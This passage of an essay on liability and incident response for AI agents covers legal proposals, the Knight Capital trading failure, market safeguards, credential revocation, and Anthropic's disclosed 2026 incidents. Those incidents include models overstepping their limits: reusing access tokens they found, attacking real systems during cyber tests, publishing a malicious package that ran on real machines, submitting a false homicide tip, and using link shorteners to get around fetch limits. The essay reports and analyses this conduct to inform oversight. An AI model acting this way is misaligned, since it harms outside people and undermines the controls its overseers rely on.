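Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Limiting liability to such models would leave out less capable ones, which can still lose people's money. There is a good case for making developers strictly liable for harm that escapes from a test, because the developer is usually the only party in control during the test and the only one able to prevent the loss. A developer would pay only if the harm reached outsiders,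 so the rule would mainly encourage better containment. Opponents could still say that it would discourage safety testing, which often involves provoking dangerous behaviour on purpose.

### Proposals to treat agents as animals or as legal persons

Other proposals would create new legal categories for AI agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes one from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They took the idea from medieval English law on animals.

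| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would pay for harm done by their Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. Society would mostly tolerate foxes, as medieval England did, though people there hunted wolves down.

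The analogy usefully separates danger from ownership, but it fits AI agents badly in two ways. A breeder has no control over a dog after selling it, whereas a developer may keep changing a model for years, so focusing on the owner could let the developer off too lightly. Agents can also move between categories. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, yet those agents belonged to OpenAI. If an agent counted as a wolf whenever its owner lost control of it, the owner could escape liability through its own failure. The law should keep the last owner liable for an agent that escapes control.

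Another proposal would extend legal personhood, which companies already have, to groups of people and machines. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner argued in a 2021 book that people and algorithms sometimes act together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. In such cases, the law could attribute the wrong to the whole group and make the parties behind it pay. A victim of the travel company's agents would not have to work out whether an employee's instruction or an agent's reply caused the mistake.

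It is hard to tell who belongs to such an association. The hotel agent may exchange messages with fifty other companies' programs in an afternoon, and each company would have reason to deny that it was a member. If the association is a separate legal person that pays only from its own funds, its creators could also use it to limit their liability. If it had €50,000 and the victim lost €900,000, it would pay less than 6 per cent of the loss, and a program would not mind losing the money. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or making the members cover any shortfall. The victim would then depend on the insurer and the members for payment. The new legal person would add little except someone to sue, and the victim can already sue the travel company.

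## Stopping the harm, undoing it and preventing a repeat

Even after a victim is compensated, the system that caused the harm may cause it again. Correcting the system involves four tasks, each of which requires a different amount of knowledge. The travel company's duplicate tickets illustrate all four.

| Job | What someone must know first | Duplicate tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | That it is continuing, and what would interrupt it | Pause all ticket purchases |
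| Reverse it | Which actions were wrong, and what now depends on them | Cancel the ticket that doesn't match the hotel dates |
| Repair the cause | Why it happened | Make agents check for an existing ticket before they retry |
| Change rules or incentives | Who could have prevented it, and where else it could happen | Require the same check for every agent that spends money |

The company can pause purchases before anyone knows which agent was responsible, and can start cancelling tickets as soon as it knows which ones are spare. A repair made before the cause is known is a guess, so the company should test it in a copy of the system. Fines and dismissals have to wait for a finding of fault. But someone should save the logs and settings immediately, because stopping the harm and repairing the system both change what investigators will want to examine.

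### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its staff tried to fix the problem while the harm was still growing. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

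In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

When customers' orders with this setting reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customer's order. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

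Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen lagged and didn't show the account's limit.

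The technology team looked for the bug while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so more customer orders set it off. The rollback made things worse, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden failure. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause of the bug. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

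### The market access rule

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, less than two years before Knight broke it. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must describe the controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

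Knight had limits, but crossing them didn't stop its orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, yet the final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second, and even one at $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute.

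Knight had also missed an earlier opportunity to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and restricted the system involved, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes that would prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

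In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, controls and incident response plans. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to the firm's incentive to avoid another such loss. The rule probably matters more, because a firm missing the controls is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule also protects people outside the firm. Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10 per cent, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

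### Who keeps a mistaken trade

Cancelling Knight's trades would have reversed much of its loss, but at the expense of people who had traded honestly at the prices they saw. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 per cent from the opening, and Knight had to honour the rest.

That threshold came from rules adopted after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent cut-off for that day's trades after the crash, so nobody buying during it could know which trades would stand. Suppose a trader buys a share for $20 during a crash and immediately sells a similar one for $21 as protection. If the exchange cancels only the purchase and prices then recover to $40, the trader faces a loss of $19 on the sale. Traders who fear this have good reason to stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

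In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades. For an error in a single stock, an exchange could cancel trades at least 10 per cent from a reference price if the stock cost up to $25, 5 per cent if it cost up to $50, and 3 per cent above that. When an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold rose to 30 per cent. With a reference price of $40, a trade at $37 could be cancelled as an isolated error, but would stand in an event affecting 20 or more stocks. The higher threshold limits mass cancellations, which leave many more traders unsure of what they own. Because the test is based on price, exchanges can apply it the same day, before anyone has established who was at fault.

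### Price bands and trading halts

Preventing absurd trades is better than cancelling them. In 2010 regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In April 2013 they began replacing these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prohibits trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares the band is 5 per cent for most of the day, so a share that has been trading at $40 can't immediately sell for less than $38. Before these rules, Accenture shares had sold for one cent. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

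Regulators also tightened the market-wide trading halts. The old ones required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the flash crash fell just short of that. Under the new rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

On 24 August 2015 the halts for individual stocks added to the disruption. Share prices fell sharply at the opening after a slump in China, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 funds and stocks that day. Many were exchange-traded funds like SPY. Arbitrage by dealers normally keeps such a fund's price close to the value of its basket of shares, but dealers can't do this safely when trading in part of the basket has stopped.

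Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts and three of them are halted. Each could reopen anywhere from its last price to 20 per cent lower, so the fund's value is uncertain by 6 per cent (0.3 × 20). A cautious dealer will offer to buy only at a low price, or won't offer at all. The fund's price then falls, which can halt the fund as well. The Wall Street Journal reported that a fund of consumer-goods companies fell 32 per cent that morning while its holdings fell 9 per cent. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen halted stocks. For example, they extend a halt when the reopening price would be too extreme.

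Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to interrupt. If people expect trading to stop at a 7 per cent fall, those who want to sell will hurry to do so at 5 or 6 per cent. The economist Hui Chen and colleagues built a model in which this makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On the fourth day of the new rules, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator abandoned them that evening.

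The American evidence is more favourable. Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and brokers found no rush to sell as prices neared the threshold. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, but they had detailed trading data. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 still closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less, so these lower closes don't mean the halts failed. A pause can help when prices fall because buyers are temporarily missing, as the five-second pause in 2010 probably did, but it can't remove the cause when prices fall because of bad news.

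### How much of an agent system to stop

A company with a team of AI agents can stop one agent, cut the link between two of them, or stop them all. Stopping one agent is enough if its own behaviour is the problem and nothing will restart or replace it. An orchestrator that gets no reply from the stopped agent may create another with the same instructions, so the company has to block replacements too.

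Cutting a link makes sense when both agents work properly alone. The two booksellers could have stopped their runaway textbook price by preventing either program from reading the other's price. But the remaining agents must be notified that the link is gone, or they may keep using old information, as dealers had to when shares in a fund's basket stopped trading. If the hotel agent is offline, the flight agent shouldn't treat rooms listed yesterday as still available.

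The company should stop the whole system if the harm is spreading or nobody can tell where it comes from, even if it isn't certain there is a fault. If a pause costs £40 a minute in lost bookings and a real fault would cost £500 a minute, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 8 per cent. The calculation changes if stopping is itself dangerous. For example, an agent that has cancelled a traveller's old hotel but not yet booked the new one should finish or undo that change before it shuts down.

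None of this stops agents that belong to other companies. Under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, a company can still refuse messages and payments from those agents, but members need to agree beforehand on who may suspend an agent for everyone.

### Revoking an agent's credentials

Shutting down a program doesn't cancel the permissions it has handed out. If the orchestrator has given credentials to five sub-agents, they may keep booking after it stops. This is fairly easy to fix if the credentials are macaroons, because every macaroon derived from the orchestrator's contains the same serial number. The issuer can disable the orchestrator and all its sub-agents by rejecting that number. The issuer can disable the hotel agent alone only if the orchestrator added that agent's name as a restriction when it created the credential. The hotel agent can't remove the name, so the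 issuer can reject any request that carries it.

Signed delegation tokens are harder to revoke because a website can check the signature without contacting the company. Unless the website also checks a list of revoked tokens, it will accept a token until the token expires. If a token lasts ten minutes and lets an agent spend £300 a minute, the agent could spend up to £3,000 after the company decides to stop it. Shorter lifetimes reduce this amount, but agents then need new tokens more often and will stop working if the issuer goes offline.

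The company must also look for credentials that its model used but the company never issued. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests to the server behind it. Anthropic could stop the model, but only the map's owner could replace the tokens.

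### Making actions reversible

Companies can make agents' mistakes easier to undo by dividing an action into stages. The hotel agent could reserve a refundable room, wait until the flight agent confirms its dates, and only then make the final payment. If something goes wrong before the payment, the company cancels the reservation. If something goes wrong afterward, the company needs a compensating action, such as a refund or a new booking, which costs money and may not restore the original situation.

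The order of reversal matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones. If the flight agent booked the wrong week and the hotel agent matched it, cancelling only the flight leaves the traveller with a room for the wrong week. The company should trace what followed from the wrong date and secure replacements before it cancels anything the traveller needs. Reversing individual actions also doesn't fix the fault that caused them. Meta restored 210 copies of the Colombian cartoon on appeal, but the cartoon's entry in its image bank kept causing removals.

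Some actions can't be undone. In one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and the package ran on 15 real systems, according to Forkast. Deleting the package would prevent further downloads but wouldn't undo what had happened on those machines. The remaining options are to warn the owners, help them clean up and pay for the damage. Publishing software, sending an email and disclosing personal data should therefore be checked beforehand, because nobody can rely on correcting them afterwards.

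### Anthropic's late discoveries

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models were told to break into fictional machines and, in their prompts, that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests with Anthropic, had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic contained the problem first, as Knight should have done. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily paused some training.

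Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for incidents missed one. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read and did, but overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The original estimate of the damage was wrong because people had searched only where they expected internet access, so a company that contains an incident quickly should still assume that its first count is too low.

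In October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of mistake. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote in the tip form that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. It submitted the form with the name and contact details blank.

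Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Philadelphia police said the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's report gives 8 October, when its technical review was complete. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

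The nine or ten days between discovery and notification are harder to defend than the 72 before them, when Anthropic couldn't report the false tip because it hadn't noticed it. On 28 September Anthropic had no way of knowing whether detectives were following the tip, but the police could have checked within minutes. They needed to know only that the tip was false and when it arrived. Anthropic could have supplied the technical explanation later.

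Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories. One involves sensitive forms. In the other three, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic says that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal, but it is the company responsible, and its judgement covers only the cases it has found.

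Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all these cases in tests. Such tools are necessary, but they may miss the next variation, as Knight's checklist did. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This broader measure doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do next, but models may behave differently on an imitation of the web, so some problems could appear only after release.

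Monitoring can stop an action only if it detects the action before it is complete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of the logs two months later would be too late to do any of this. Timing also mattered when contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used it for work outside their assignments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

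### Reporting without blame, or penalties

Anthropic published these incidents itself, and a heavy fine for doing so might discourage other companies from disclosing theirs. Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly had the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

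The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the programme. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

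An AI company's incentives are similar but stronger, because outsiders may never discover what happened. Suppose a regulator fines a company £100,000 for each incident it reports, and has a 2 per cent chance of discovering one the company conceals. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed £5 million (100,000 ÷ 0.02) for reporting to be cheaper on average. If reported incidents carried no fine, a much smaller penalty would be enough.

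The argument for penalties is that companies also need a reason to prevent incidents. Unlike a pilot, whose life is at stake on the next flight, a company that can report a mistake, apologise and carry on may spend too little on controls. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to report, so it would look better than one that scans 481 million transcripts.

The best compromise is to protect prompt and honest reports of unintentional incidents from fines, and to penalise concealment, missing controls and failure to repair a known weakness. The market access rule already punishes missing controls, whether or not they cause a loss. Victims should keep their right to compensation, since they never agreed to give it up for better data. Reports should go to a body other than the one that imposes fines, and someone independent needs to check them. Bot Mutiny recounts that Conrad Stosz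 of the AI oversight lab Transluce told TechCrunch it was encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but that they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents are meant to help developers learn from each other's failures, as airlines do. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they miss harms that nobody noticed and those that a company settled privately. No journalist could have written about the false tip before Anthropic disclosed it, because it was one piece of spam among others on a police website.

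Near misses are even less likely to appear, although much of what aviation learned came from them. When a reviewer catches a wrong booking just before payment, or an agent tries to open a forbidden file and fails, nobody outside the company hears about it. Legal reporting duties don't fill this gap either. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and probably excludes a fabricated tip.

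Databases also count incidents without counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so a popular model may have more entries than a dangerous one simply because more people use it. Tests can count both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, or 21 per cent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which is no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests, and had switched off the usual safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But another laboratory can repeat the test after a repair to see whether the rate falls, which a list of news stories can't show.
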